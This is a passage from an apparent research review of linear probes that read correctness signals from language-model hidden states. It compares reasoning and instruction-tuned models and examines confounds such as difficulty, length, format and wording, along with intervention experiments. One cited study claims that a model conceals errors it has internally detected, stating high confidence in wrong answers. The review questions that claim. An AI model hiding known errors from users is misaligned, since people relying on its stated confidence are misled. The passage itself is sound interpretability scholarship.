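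Deng attributes the difference between families to their alignment recipes, but the paper's fine-tuning experiment suggests that the starting model matters too. Training base models only on right outputs deepened the dip from 0.13 to 0.36 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 0.23 to 0.38 in Qwen2.5-7B, but shrank it from 0.05 to 0.02 in Llama-3-8B. When the training also penalised wrong preferences in the middle layers, the dip fell to 0.04 and 0.07 in the two Qwen models, which still answered at least 99.6% of the test items correctly. Training can thus change the depth at which a model settles on the right answer without visibly changing its answers.

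Another test supports the idea that late layers make the correction. When Deng removed the contribution of the last 15% of layers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy fell only from 98% to 95%. As the mechanism predicts, the answer changed on 11% of items in the third with the deepest dips and on none in the third with the shallowest.

A correctness probe could still work in the middle layers despite a dip, because it can use a reversed preference as well as a correct one. Probes work best in the middle layers of many instruction-tuned models, and this could be true even when those layers lean towards the wrong answer. It is unclear how far this extends to reasoning models, because the answers here were single words with no chain of thought.

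### Reinforcement learning against distillation

If the adjustment hypothesis is right, reinforcement learning and distillation might adjust the signal differently. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, claim that they do. For every trace, they subtract the hidden state at the start of the thinking block from the one at its end, at each layer. They average these differences over 10,000 right traces and 10,000 wrong ones, which gives two centres. The score for a new trace is its average distance from the centre of the right ones:

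*d* = (1/*L*) Σₗ ‖Δ*h*ₗ − *V*ₗ‖

Here *L* is the number of layers, Δ*h*ₗ is the trace's difference at layer *l*, and *V*ₗ is the centre of the correct traces at that layer. To answer a problem, the method ranks 64 solutions by *d* and takes a majority vote among the 16 with the lowest *d*.

Liang and colleagues compared two models tuned by reinforcement learning, Nemotron-1.5B and Polaris-4B, with two trained by imitation, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Qwen3-4B. They also ran models on each other's traces, which kept the text fixed while the network changed. On the 2024 AIME, ranking their own solutions barely improved the imitation-trained models' accuracy. Running Nemotron on the DeepSeek model's traces raised accuracy from 76.7% with a plain vote to 80.0%. Using Polaris to rank Qwen3-4B's solutions raised accuracy to 83.3%, compared with 80.0% when Qwen3-4B ranked them itself.

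The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so each of these gains is a single problem. Other results in the paper do not fit the claimed divide. Polaris, despite its reinforcement learning, also stayed at 80.0% when it ranked its own solutions this way. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a distilled model, rose from 90.0% to 93.3%. The only sizeable improvement on this exam came when Nemotron ranked its own solutions and rose from 56.7% to 70.0%, or four problems. Because there is only one clear case, and that model is a different size, the experiment cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from other differences between the models.

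Liang and colleagues attribute the supposed divide to negative feedback. They argue that imitation shows a model only correct solutions, while reinforcement learning also shows it which of its attempts are wrong. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues varied negative feedback in a controlled experiment on recall. They trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct on rare facts it did not know and tested it on common facts it had previously failed to retrieve.

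| Training method | Held-out facts recalled |
|---|---|
| Imitate supplied answers | 0.96% |
| Imitate its own right answers, sampled once | 2.40% |
| Imitate its own right answers, sampled afresh throughout | 9.62% |
| Reinforcement learning on answers sampled once | 3.37% |
| Reinforcement learning on answers sampled afresh throughout | 10.1% |

With fresh samples, adding negative feedback made no detectable difference (10.1% against 9.62%). Most of the gain came from drawing new samples as the model changed. This removes a reason to assume that negative feedback is decisive, but it doesn't refute the explanation in *CLUE*, because recall is different from a readable correctness signal.

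The order is reversed for identifying the right answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that the distilled models consistently outperformed SimpleRL in both probe accuracy and written answers. DeepSeek's distilled model and SimpleRL started from the same mathematics model, so the starting point does not explain the difference between them. However, the distilled model was trained on traces from a far larger model, and the quality of those traces may matter more than the training method.

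*CLUE* also reports that, in its reasoning models, the distance between the centres of right and wrong traces grows with depth and typically peaks in the final layers. But hidden states tend to get longer with depth, which increases the spread around each centre as well as the distance between them, so a larger distance doesn't necessarily mean that right and wrong traces overlap less. The paper's two-dimensional plots do show clearer clusters in the late layers, but they include no base or instruction-tuned model for comparison, so they don't show that training moved the signal there.

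### Which hypothesis does each result favour?

| Result | What the study measured | Hypothesis it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Base models do well before answering, and training adds little (Zhang, Li and colleagues) | Which answer is right, last layer | Adjustment or text over creation |
| Hidden states follow the source of the chain of thought (Zhang, Li and colleagues) | Which answer is right, last layer | Text |
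| Instruction tuning adds information in the reply (Waldis and colleagues) | The right judgement, all layers | Text or adjustment |
| Statements stay similar and questions diverge (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues) | Similarity of hidden states, all layers | Adjustment, but not of correctness |
| Late steps predict the outcome better than early ones (Sun and colleagues) | The model's own correctness, all layers | Text |
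| Distillation makes the end of the reasoning readable earlier (Sun and colleagues) | Position in the solution, all layers | Adjustment, but not of correctness |
| Instruction tuning deepens the dip in Qwen2.5 (Deng) | Preference between two answers, all layers | Adjustment |
| Models tuned by reinforcement learning rank solutions better (Liang and colleagues) | The model's own correctness, layers combined | None, because the differences are too small |

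For reasoning models, the text hypothesis has the best support and the creation hypothesis has the least. But post-training could still have created a signal for whether the model's own answer is correct. The probes on base models predicted which answer is right, and a model can encode that without encoding whether its own answer matches. The text also cannot explain every change across the layers. In *Wrong Before Right*, the Qwen2.5 models were given the same prompts before and after instruction tuning and still settled on their answers differently.

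## Does the probe read correctness or something that goes with it?

A correctness probe can score well by using anything in the hidden state that tends to accompany right answers, such as signs of an easy question, a familiar topic, a short response or a particular dataset. Researchers call such a property a confound. Reasoning and instruction-tuned models fail on different questions and write at different lengths, so a confound may help the probe more in one model than in the other. Confounds could therefore account for part of the difference between their layer profiles.

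### Question difficulty

Suppose a model attempts two questions ten times each. It gets the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. A probe gives every attempt at the easy question a score of 0.9 and every attempt at the hard one 0.1, so it knows nothing about individual attempts. The ten right and ten wrong attempts form 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the right attempt is at the easy question and the wrong one at the hard question, so the right one scores higher. In 18 pairs both attempts are at the same question and tie, and in one pair the order is reversed. The AUROC is

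(81 + 18/2) / 100 = 0.90

Within each question every pair ties, so the AUROC there is 0.5.

Real data can come close to this example. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B with thinking on, using 750 easy and 750 hard MATH problems. After four tokens of reasoning, a linear probe on the last layer predicted whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.84. The best baseline, which combined next-token entropy with length, reached 0.59 after eight tokens.

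But the baseline left out difficulty. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so about 73% of its right answers came from easy problems and about 82% of its wrong answers from hard ones. A classifier given only a problem's group would reach an AUROC of about 0.77, most of the way from chance to 0.84. Within the groups, the probe's AUROC after four tokens was 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones. These values are well above chance, but each group covers two of the five levels of MATH, so a probe could still be separating easier problems from harder ones within a group.

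Another way to deal with a confound is to subtract it from the hidden states. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, did this for prompt length, using 444 programming tasks and one attempt at each by Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. A linear probe read the last prompt token and predicted whether the code would pass its tests. For each number *h*ⱼ in the hidden state, a regression on the training tasks estimated how it changes with the number of prompt tokens *n*. Di Cicco then replaced *h*ⱼ with what the regression could not explain:

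*r*ⱼ = *h*ⱼ − (*a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ*n*)

This step, called residualisation, lowered the AUROC from 0.881 to 0.842. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657, and more flexible models of prompt length did no better.

Prompt length therefore explains little of the signal. But length is a poor measure of difficulty, since a short task can be hard. The tasks are labelled easy, medium or hard, but Di Cicco did not use those labels as a baseline or remove their effect from the hidden states. A probe at the end of a prompt can also predict only the model's chance of solving the task, which is itself a kind of difficulty specific to this model. The study covered only layers 29 to 36 of 36, where the cross-validated AUROC stayed between 0.873 and 0.878, so it cannot show whether the signal was weaker in earlier layers.

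This early signal may be less useful when a model reasons for longer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) searches all layers and several tokens at the end of the prompt for the probe that best predicts success. At high reasoning effort, the signal became harder to read. A small neural network recovered it on some tasks, but its predictions of success rates deteriorated more than the linear probe's did. The signal may be harder to read because long reasoning lets the model solve many of the problems that look hard from the prompt. If so, information about difficulty would raise a probe's score more in an instruction-tuned model than in a reasoning model, at least early in the response.

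### Comparing attempts at the same question

Comparing only attempts at the same question removes differences in difficulty. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, sampled 32 traces per question from four models and kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong trace. For each question, they computed the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right trace scored higher, then averaged these shares across questions. This average is a within-question AUROC, and the probe in the example above would score exactly 0.5 on it.

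The researchers first trained an ordinary linear probe on last-layer activations from about 15% of the way through each trace to predict whether the final answer would be right. The table gives the probe's AUROC across questions, then within them. BBH is a set of logic puzzles about putting three objects in order.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.72 → 0.56 | 0.65 → 0.49 | 0.72 → 0.53 |
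| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.63 → 0.62 | 0.65 → 0.51 | 0.68 → 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking on | 0.72 → 0.53 | 0.64 → 0.51 | 0.77 → 0.53 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.65 → 0.50 | 0.68 → 0.54 | 0.71 → 0.51 |

In 11 of the 12 cases, most of the early signal disappears. The exception is the distilled model on GSM8K, where the AUROC hardly changes. On that dataset, the control reverses the comparison for the matched pair in the first two rows, from a 0.09 lead for the instruction-tuned model across questions to a 0.06 lead for the distilled model within questions. The paper gives no intervals for these values, and a model that rarely fails on GSM8K has few questions with both correct and incorrect answers, so the reversal needs replication. It does show that question difficulty can change which model appears to have the stronger signal.

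Later in the trace, the signal remains when the control is applied. He et al. also trained a probe on the hidden state just before the answer, using one greedy trace per question.

| Within-question AUROC | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 15% into the trace | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| GSM8K, just before the answer | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MATH, 15% into the trace | 0.49 | 0.51 |
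| MATH, just before the answer | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| BBH, 15% into the trace | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| BBH, just before the answer | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The last layer of both models separates correct attempts from incorrect ones, and on MATH the distilled model leads by only 0.04. Zhang and colleagues found a large gap for the same two models and layer when they pooled different MATH problems. Some of their gap may therefore reflect which problems each model got wrong, although the two studies also read different tokens and used different training data.

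The distilled model's lead on BBH is much larger, at 0.27, but it was measured on about 75 test questions, only some of which had both correct and incorrect responses. He and colleagues also counted a response as wrong if they could not extract an answer from it. If some of the distilled model's long traces stopped early or ignored the required format, the probe could have detected those failures instead of mistakes in reasoning.

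Training can use the same control as testing. In their own method, He and colleagues show the probe a right and a wrong trace of the same question, at about the same relative position, and minimise

−log σ(*s*(*h*⁺) − *s*(*h*⁻))

where *s* is a linear score, *h*⁺ the state from the right trace and *h*⁻ the state from the wrong one. Whatever the question adds to both scores cancels in the difference, so the probe gains nothing by recognising hard questions. On the last part of the trace, this gave within-question AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77 for the instruction-tuned Llama and 0.75 to 0.94 for the distilled one. The distilled model was again clearly ahead on MATH and BBH but not on GSM8K.

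In another experiment, He et al. cut GSM8K traces from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B at various points, added "The answer is" and sampled 128 completions. Near the start, almost no completions were right, yet a probe across questions already predicted well whether the full trace would be correct. The probe's AUROC fell as the traces went on, then rose again. They suggest that the influence of the question fades first and that information about the answer builds up later.

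A layer profile measured across questions could combine two curves in the same way. Question difficulty might be most readable in the middle layers and the quality of the attempt in the late layers, or the reverse. The peak of the combined curve would then depend on how much the questions in the dataset vary in difficulty.

### Knowledge that any model has

A question can be hard for every model, or for one model that happens not to know a particular fact. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, separated these cases by predicting a model's correctness from another model's hidden states. Both models read the same question, and the probe read its last token. The researchers measured

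gap = AUROC from the model's own states − best AUROC from another model's states

A positive gap would suggest that the model's own states contain information about how likely it is to answer correctly that an outside observer lacks. The main experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with probes on every fifth layer and the last layer.

On the full test sets, the gap mostly vanished. For mathematics, even an embedding model, which turns text into vectors and never answers questions, predicted success about as well as the answering model's own states. But this test can miss private knowledge, because the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. A probe that perfectly predicted Gemma's success from Gemma's states would also be right about Llama on about 80% of the factual questions,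 without any information about Llama.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because a probe could then learn simply to reverse the other model's signal. The table gives the gap at the best layer and includes the larger Qwen3-32B as an additional source of hidden states. TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Mintaka test factual knowledge, and GSM1K contains grade-school mathematics problems.

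| Model that answers | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Mintaka | MATH | GSM1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.081 | +0.035 | +0.056 | +0.005 | −0.145 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.030 | +0.042 | +0.065 | −0.007 | −0.090 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.039 | +0.031 | +0.033 | +0.011 | −0.096 |

Probes predict whether a model's answers are correct better from its own states than from another model's on factual questions, but not on mathematics. On GSM1K, the model's own states do clearly worse, though each pair of the three main models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems.

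The factual gap was near zero in the early layers, became reliably positive from about layer 10 to 15 (25% to 40% of depth) and grew towards the end. Ashuach and colleagues connect this rise to the layers where models retrieve facts from memory. On MATH, the gap stayed near zero at every depth. A probe in the first quarter of the network thus seems to read mainly properties of the question. In mathematics, this may be true of all layers before the model starts to answer.

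The private signal for facts is weak. Averaged over layers, the published gaps and percentages imply that probes on a model's own states reached an AUROC of about 0.50 to 0.57 on the factual questions where models disagreed. Some of the gap also comes from low scores for probes on the other model's states. If a probe meant to predict Llama's correctness from Gemma's states instead reads whether Gemma will succeed, it is wrong wherever the two models disagree, which can push its AUROC below 0.5. The gap would still reflect a private signal, but part of that signal would be information in Gemma's states about Gemma's own correctness.

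Much of the public signal may come from the topic. When the researchers reduced questions to their nouns and named entities, probes kept a substantial part of their performance on factual questions and MATH. They did not on GSM1K, so the structure of the problem seems to matter more there.

None of the main models was a reasoning model, but the same test would work for a reasoning model and an instruction-tuned model with the same base. A researcher could use the states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the end of the question to predict, layer by layer, whether DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B answers correctly. If those states predicted this as well as the distilled model's own states, a high score for the distilled model would not show that its training had added self-knowledge. The experiment would have to focus on problems that only one of the two models solves, because models with the same base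 probably agree even more often than Llama and Gemma do.

### What the visible text gives away

Once a model has started to write, a probe can use the wording of the response. The experiments on the looped model Ouro-RLTT tested this by comparing several predictors of whether the eventual answer would be right. They used logic questions and responses that had stated no answer within 48 tokens.

| Predictor | AUROC | Advantage of the hidden states (95% interval) |
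|---|---|---|
| Probability of the 48 tokens | 0.515 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| Weighted word and character counts | 0.641 | 0.118 (0.032 to 0.206) |
| Proof depth and prompt length | 0.686 | 0.073 (−0.014 to 0.162) |
| Fine-tuned language model that reads the text | 0.770 | −0.012 (−0.081 to 0.054) |
| Hidden states | 0.758 | – |

The advantage in the third row is the gain from adding the hidden states to a baseline that also included token probabilities. Both text classifiers read the prompt and the response.

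The probe's advantage over token probabilities is large, but it shrinks or disappears against stronger baselines. A baseline that uses only two facts about the question reaches 0.686. The fine-tuned text classifier, DeBERTa-v3-large, matches the probe, but its result depends heavily on how the responses are labelled. When *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* labelled each response by the first final answer it gave instead of the last, the classifier fell to 0.523 while the probe stayed at 0.777. A different classifier, based on Qwen2.5-1.5B, had reached only 0.552 with the original labels. A poor score from one text classifier is therefore weak evidence that the text lacks information about correctness.

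A second experiment, on 1,164 harder questions, was designed from the start to account for difficulty. Its baseline combined token probabilities with six facts about each question, including the proof depth and the correct option. This baseline reached an AUROC of 0.681, almost the same as the 0.683 from hidden states. Combining the baseline with hidden states gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109.

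The results also depend on how the probe combines hidden states with baseline features. Earlier versions of the analysis compressed 24,576 hidden-state values together with a handful of baseline features, and the baseline features ended up with about 0.01% of the weight. The "combined" probe therefore relied almost entirely on hidden states and could not be used to measure how much difficulty explained. The corrected version compresses only the hidden states and adds the other features afterwards.

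The probe passed the within-question test on this task. In 73 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, it scored the right answer higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. A classifier that counted words did as well as the probe, at 75%, so here too the visible text contained much of the information.

Even when both responses were to the same question, the wrong one usually reached its final answer sooner (in 78% of a larger set of 237 pairs). When it did, the probe picked the right response 76% of the time, compared with only 52% in the other pairs. The probe may therefore have detected early signs that the model was about to rush to an answer. Whether rushing counts as a confound depends on the research question. It is a real difference between the two responses, but a probe could detect it even if the model did not represent whether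 its answer was right.

The result also did not clearly transfer to GSM8K or to Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the checkpoint that became Ouro-RLTT after further reinforcement learning. The probe picked the right answer in 53% of 253 pairs on GSM8K (interval 45% to 61%) and in 57% of 102 pairs on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking (interval 46% to 67%), and both intervals include the 50% expected by chance.

Researchers can control for wording by changing whether an answer is correct while keeping almost all of its text the same. Miglani and colleagues did this by making small changes to the meaning of programs, and their results support a link between probe scores and correctness that goes beyond style. However, the probes did not consistently outperform the model's own confidence. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) tested whether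 training on pairs of programs that differ only in the fault that makes one incorrect gives a better signal.

Reasoning models write far more evidence about their answers than instruction-tuned models do. A text classifier trained separately on each model's responses would show how much of the gap in probe results can be reproduced from the text alone.

### Long traces and the problems that remain

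Length is another confound, which is why Furuya and Tanimura checked StALT among responses of similar length.

Length can also change which problems are in a probe's data. In David's experiment, all 1,500 traces contributed a hidden state after four tokens, but only 566 were still running after 512. The model had finished most of the easy problems by then. In a plot of AUROC against the number of tokens, later points therefore come from a harder set of problems. A probe that relies on difficulty can no longer use it to separate correct answers from incorrect ones at those later points, because nearly all the remaining problems are hard.

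David found that AUROC declined at later tokens. However, the probe's accuracy stayed nearly constant within the easy and hard groups, and early AUROC remained above 0.84 when the analysis included only long traces. The decline came mostly from the change in the sample rather than a weakening signal.

The same selection would distort a comparison at a fixed token position. After 500 tokens, an instruction-tuned model has finished most of its solutions, so its remaining responses are unusually long. Most of a reasoning model's traces have barely begun by then. Comparing both models at the same fraction of their responses, or at the final answer, keeps all the problems in the sample. Neither choice makes the text comparable, since 15% of a short solution may be one sentence and 15% of a long trace may be a complete attempt.

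A length limit can even determine whether an answer is labeled correct. David stopped generation at 512 tokens, and the reported accuracies imply about 620 wrong answers. If most of the 566 traces that reached the limit had no answer, they made up most of the wrong answers, and the probe was largely predicting whether the model would finish in time. This effect can be large. In the looped-model experiments on GSM8K, 60.6% of answers counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens, while 94.2% of the answers that could be read were correct with a limit of 448.

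A limit on output length hurts reasoning models more than instruction-tuned ones. It can also inflate probe scores for reasoning models if researchers count unfinished traces as wrong, because a probe can easily recognise unfinished traces.

### Dataset format

Features of the dataset can produce a perfect probe score and a convincing layer profile. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* covers 750 questions that Qwen3-14B answered with thinking off. The probe predicted which of three kinds of reasoning a question required, and each kind came from its own dataset:

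| Kind of reasoning | Dataset | Options per question | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive (applying rules) | LogiQA 2.0 | 4 | 73.2% |
| Inductive (generalising from patterns) | ARC-Challenge | 4 | 93.6% |
| Abductive (finding the best explanation) | αNLI | 2 | 91.2% |

Probe accuracy was near chance in the early layers and rose to 100% at layer 32 of 40. The researchers then subtracted everything that dataset identity, number of options and response length could linearly predict. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the chance level of 33.3%. They conclude that format explains the whole separation.

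That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Each kind of reasoning occurs in only one dataset, so subtracting each dataset's average also subtracts the average of each kind of reasoning. If one number in the hidden state averages 5 for deductive questions and 1 for inductive ones, both averages become 0, whether format or reasoning caused the difference. A linear probe would drop to about chance in either case. The paper acknowledges that the procedure may also remove a genuine signal. Neither this design nor the 100% accuracy can show whether the probe detects format or reasoning.

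Researchers often report that the performance of a correctness probe rises from near chance to a peak at 80% of depth. Here, a label that coincided exactly with the dataset produced the same profile. All prompts end in the same words, so the representation of the last token contains no information about the question until attention moves it there. A late peak at that token is therefore no evidence that the model has computed something as demanding as a judgement of its own answer.

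A probe trained on pooled datasets of different difficulty can use question format to predict correctness. Given the accuracies in the table, a classifier that received only the name of each question's dataset would predict whether the model answers correctly with an AUROC of about 0.69. Training a separate probe for each dataset, as Zhang and colleagues did, removes this cue. Prompts can introduce a different cue even within one dataset. In the comparison by Xiros and colleagues, the most explicit hint appeared only with unsolvable problems.

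The dataset cue can also be more useful for one kind of model than the other. If an instruction-tuned model solves most of GSM8K and almost none of AIME, recognising the dataset is nearly enough to predict whether its answers are correct. The cue helps the probe much less with a reasoning model that solves most problems in both.

### Controls for a layer comparison

Several studies that examined both kinds of model used some of these controls, but usually at a single layer or for a different label.

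| Control | What it rules out | Use in studies of both kinds of model |
|---|---|---|
| Compare attempts at the same question | Question difficulty | He and colleagues, last layer |
| Compare questions within levels of difficulty | Part of question difficulty | David, last layer |
| Predict one model's correctness from another's states | Knowledge that models share | None found for a matched pair |
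| Have one model read the other's text | Differences in what the models write | Zhang, Li and colleagues, last layer, for which answer is right |
| Train a classifier on the visible text | Wording | None found |
| Compare responses of similar length | Length | Furuya and Tanimura, one reasoning model; *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, for behaviours |
| Train and test within one dataset | Dataset format | Zhang and colleagues, last layer; He and colleagues, last layer |

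Ashuach and colleagues measured their gap at several depths, but their main models were all instruction-tuned. The looped-model experiments have the most thorough baselines, but their early probe combines several layers of one unusual model, so it doesn't show how results vary from layer to layer.

Each control has to be repeated at every layer, because a confound's effect can vary across layers. In a hypothetical example, probes on two models both peak at an AUROC of 0.80 across questions at 50% of depth. If the within-question AUROC at that depth is 0.55 for the first model and 0.75 for the second, the first model's peak comes mostly from question difficulty, while the second's comes mostly from the quality of the attempt.

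The within-question test also needs questions on which both models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. If a model solves a question with probability *p*, the chance that *m* independent attempts include both outcomes is

1 − *p*ᵐ − (1 − *p*)ᵐ

With 32 attempts, the chance of getting both correct and incorrect answers to a question is 97% for *p* = 0.90 but only 28% for *p* = 0.99. Many easy questions therefore drop out of the test for a reasoning model but stay in for the instruction-tuned model, which still gets them wrong now and then, so each model's average comes from a different set of questions. Restricting the test to questions with both outcomes in both models would fix this but shrink the sample. He and colleagues collected 32 traces per question from their matched pair, which would suit this test well, but they ran their comparison only at the last layer.

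## Is correctness computed where it can be read?

A probe's layer profile shows only where correctness can be read, even if the probe passes every control for difficulty, wording and format. Interventions on the hidden states can help test whether the model computes correctness at those layers and whether the signal affects the output.

### Why a peak doesn't locate a computation

A probe's score can peak many layers after the model computes the correctness signal, because the residual stream carries the signal forward. The score also depends on the rest of the hidden state, so it can rise even if the signal never changes. For example, if layer 12 adds the signal and layers 13 to 20 remove other content that varies between questions, the signal is easier to detect at layer 20 than at layer 12.

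A later layer may also convert an already computed result into a form that a linear probe can use. Suppose layer 12 writes +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones on history questions, but uses the opposite signs on arithmetic questions. A linear probe trained at that layer on equal numbers of both does no better than chance. If layer 18 flips the sign for arithmetic, a probe trained there succeeds, although the model had already separated right from wrong answers at layer 12.

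At a single token, a peak may also only mark where attention brought in the result from an earlier token.

### What interventions can add and miss

If activation patching changes the output to match the run that supplied the hidden state, something in that state affects the output at that layer and token. It could be the topic, the wording or other information in the state rather than correctness. A patch can also fail because the copied state clashes with the surrounding text.

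Steering and removal change only one direction. If *ŵ* is a vector of length 1, usually the probe's weights rescaled, then

steering: *h* ← *h* + λ*ŵ*

removal: *h* ← *h* − (*h* · *ŵ*)*ŵ*

If steering along a direction changes the answer, that direction can affect the output. If removing the direction makes answers worse, the model depended on something encoded along it. If removing it has no effect, the information may still be present in other directions or at other tokens, or a later layer may recompute it.

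Steering along a direction and removing it both require the right direction, which a probe's weights may not supply. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, *h*₁ = *s* + *n* and *h*₂ = *n*, where *s* is +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and *n* is unrelated variation. The best linear probe computes *h*₁ − *h*₂, which equals *s*. Its weights are (1, −1), although right and wrong answers differ only in the first number. Steering along (1, −1) also changes the second number, which is unrelated to correctness. Removing that direction leaves both numbers at *n* + *s*/2, so correctness is still partly readable.

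### A signal that seems diagnostic but not causal

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* combines probes with interventions and concludes that the correctness signal is diagnostic, not causal. Nine models wrote step-by-step solutions to 100 MATH problems. A linear probe at the last token of each solution predicted whether the final answer was wrong. The researchers chose the best layer by cross-validation on these problems and tested five of the probes on 200 other problems.

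| Model | Problems solved | Best layer | Relative depth | AUROC, cross-validated | AUROC, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 27 of 28 | 96% | 0.918 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 27 of 36 | 75% | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 8 of 32 | 25% | 0.936 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 16 of 28 | 57% | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 16 of 32 | 50% | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 39 of 48 | 81% | 0.762 | – |
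| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | 32 of 64 | 50% | 0.956 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33% | 64 of 80 | 80% | 0.977 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 12 of 28 | 43% | 0.884 | 0.852 |

The researchers write that the signal is concentrated at 70% to 85% of depth, but only three of the nine best layers fall in that range. The reasoning model's best layer is at 43%.

The highest AUROC, 0.977, was not confirmed on held-out data. It comes from a 72-billion-parameter model that solved only 33% of the problems, while the 7-billion-parameter model from the same series solved 62%. A larger model should normally do better, so many of its answers may have been marked wrong for reasons other than mistakes in the solution, such as hitting the length limit. The probe would then only need to detect unfinished solutions.

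On held-out problems, AUROC was 0.852 for the reasoning model and 0.737 for Qwen2.5-7B. To control for difficulty, the researchers also sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. In the four standard models they tested, wrong solutions got higher error scores, by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations. In the reasoning model, wrong solutions got lower error scores, by 0.30 standard deviations, but only 14 problems had both right and wrong solutions, and the difference was not statistically significant. Much of the 0.852 may therefore reflect problem difficulty.

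The signal appears early in Qwen2.5-3B. After the first step of the solution, a probe on the hidden state had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that counted the words of that step. The model stated almost the same confidence in wrong solutions (4.55 out of 5) as in right ones (4.87). The researchers conclude that the model conceals errors it has detected. But in their example of a wrong solution, the model converts daily milk production to weekly production by multiplying by 30. Any reader can find that mistake by checking the calculation, but word counts don't capture it, so the gap of 0.20 partly measures how weak the text classifier is.

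The researchers ran four experiments on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B to see whether the signal could improve answers. In the first, they subtracted a multiple α of the hidden state's component along the probe direction. Setting α = 1 removes the component, and α = 2 reverses it. The 3B model's accuracy rose from 53% to 55% or 56% for α up to 5 and fell to 47% at α = 8. The 7B model's accuracy stayed between 60% and 64%. Even with 200 problems, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so these changes are hard to distinguish from noise.

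They also used the probe to choose the best of 12 solutions. This gave 62% accuracy with the smaller model and 70% with the larger one, while a majority vote gave 75% with both. When they asked the models to revise their solutions, accuracy fell by three points. When they asked for revisions only of answers known to be wrong, accuracy rose by one point.

The patching experiment used problems that a model solved on only some attempts. Hidden states from a correct solution were inserted into a new attempt.

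| Change to the hidden states | Accuracy, 3B | Accuracy, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Replace with states from a correct solution | 35% | 33% |
| Mix in 30% of those states | 52% | 20% |
| Mix in 50% | 0% | 7% |
| Subtract the error component, α = 0.5 | 65% | 47% |
| Subtract the error component, α = 2 | 61% | 47% |

### Does a failed intervention show that the signal is unused?

Two of the four experiments don't test causality. Choosing among finished solutions doesn't change the hidden states, so it can only show how well the probe ranks attempts at the same problem. In the revision experiment, even perfect knowledge of which answers were wrong added only one point. The main obstacle was that the models couldn't find better answers, which a usable error signal would not have fixed.

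The patching result has a simpler explanation too. Two solutions to a problem usually have different words at the same position, and an even mixture of the states for "triangle" and "12" may not resemble anything the later layers normally process. This would explain why the 50% mixture did more damage than full replacement in both models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, subtracting the error component raised accuracy from 33% to 47%, contrary to the paper's conclusion. But these percentages match five and seven successes in 15 trials, so the sample may be too small to support either interpretation.

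All four experiments measured accuracy. A model could use an error signal to write "wait", reopen a step or express doubt without its final answers becoming more accurate. A signal that 398 is wrong does not identify 408 as the right answer. In a reasoning model, researchers could test whether changing the signal changes how often the model rechecks its work. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports no intervention on its reasoning model, so its claim that reinforcement learning does not close the gap between detecting and correcting errors is untested.

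There is better evidence that a readable signal can lack an effect. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, studied six sizes of Pythia, a series of base models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and published checkpoints from throughout training. On four kinds of task, linear probes could read the target variable with an AUROC of at least 0.99 after only 1,000 training steps. Xun then steered along the probe direction and measured how much the right answer's logit gained on its strongest rival. Random directions of the same length served as a control:

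*z* = (effect − average effect of random directions) / standard deviation of those effects

In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, *z* lay between −2 and 2. In the other five, steering made answers worse in four early checkpoints and better in one, with *z* = 2.49. About two of the 48 would fall outside that range by chance alone.

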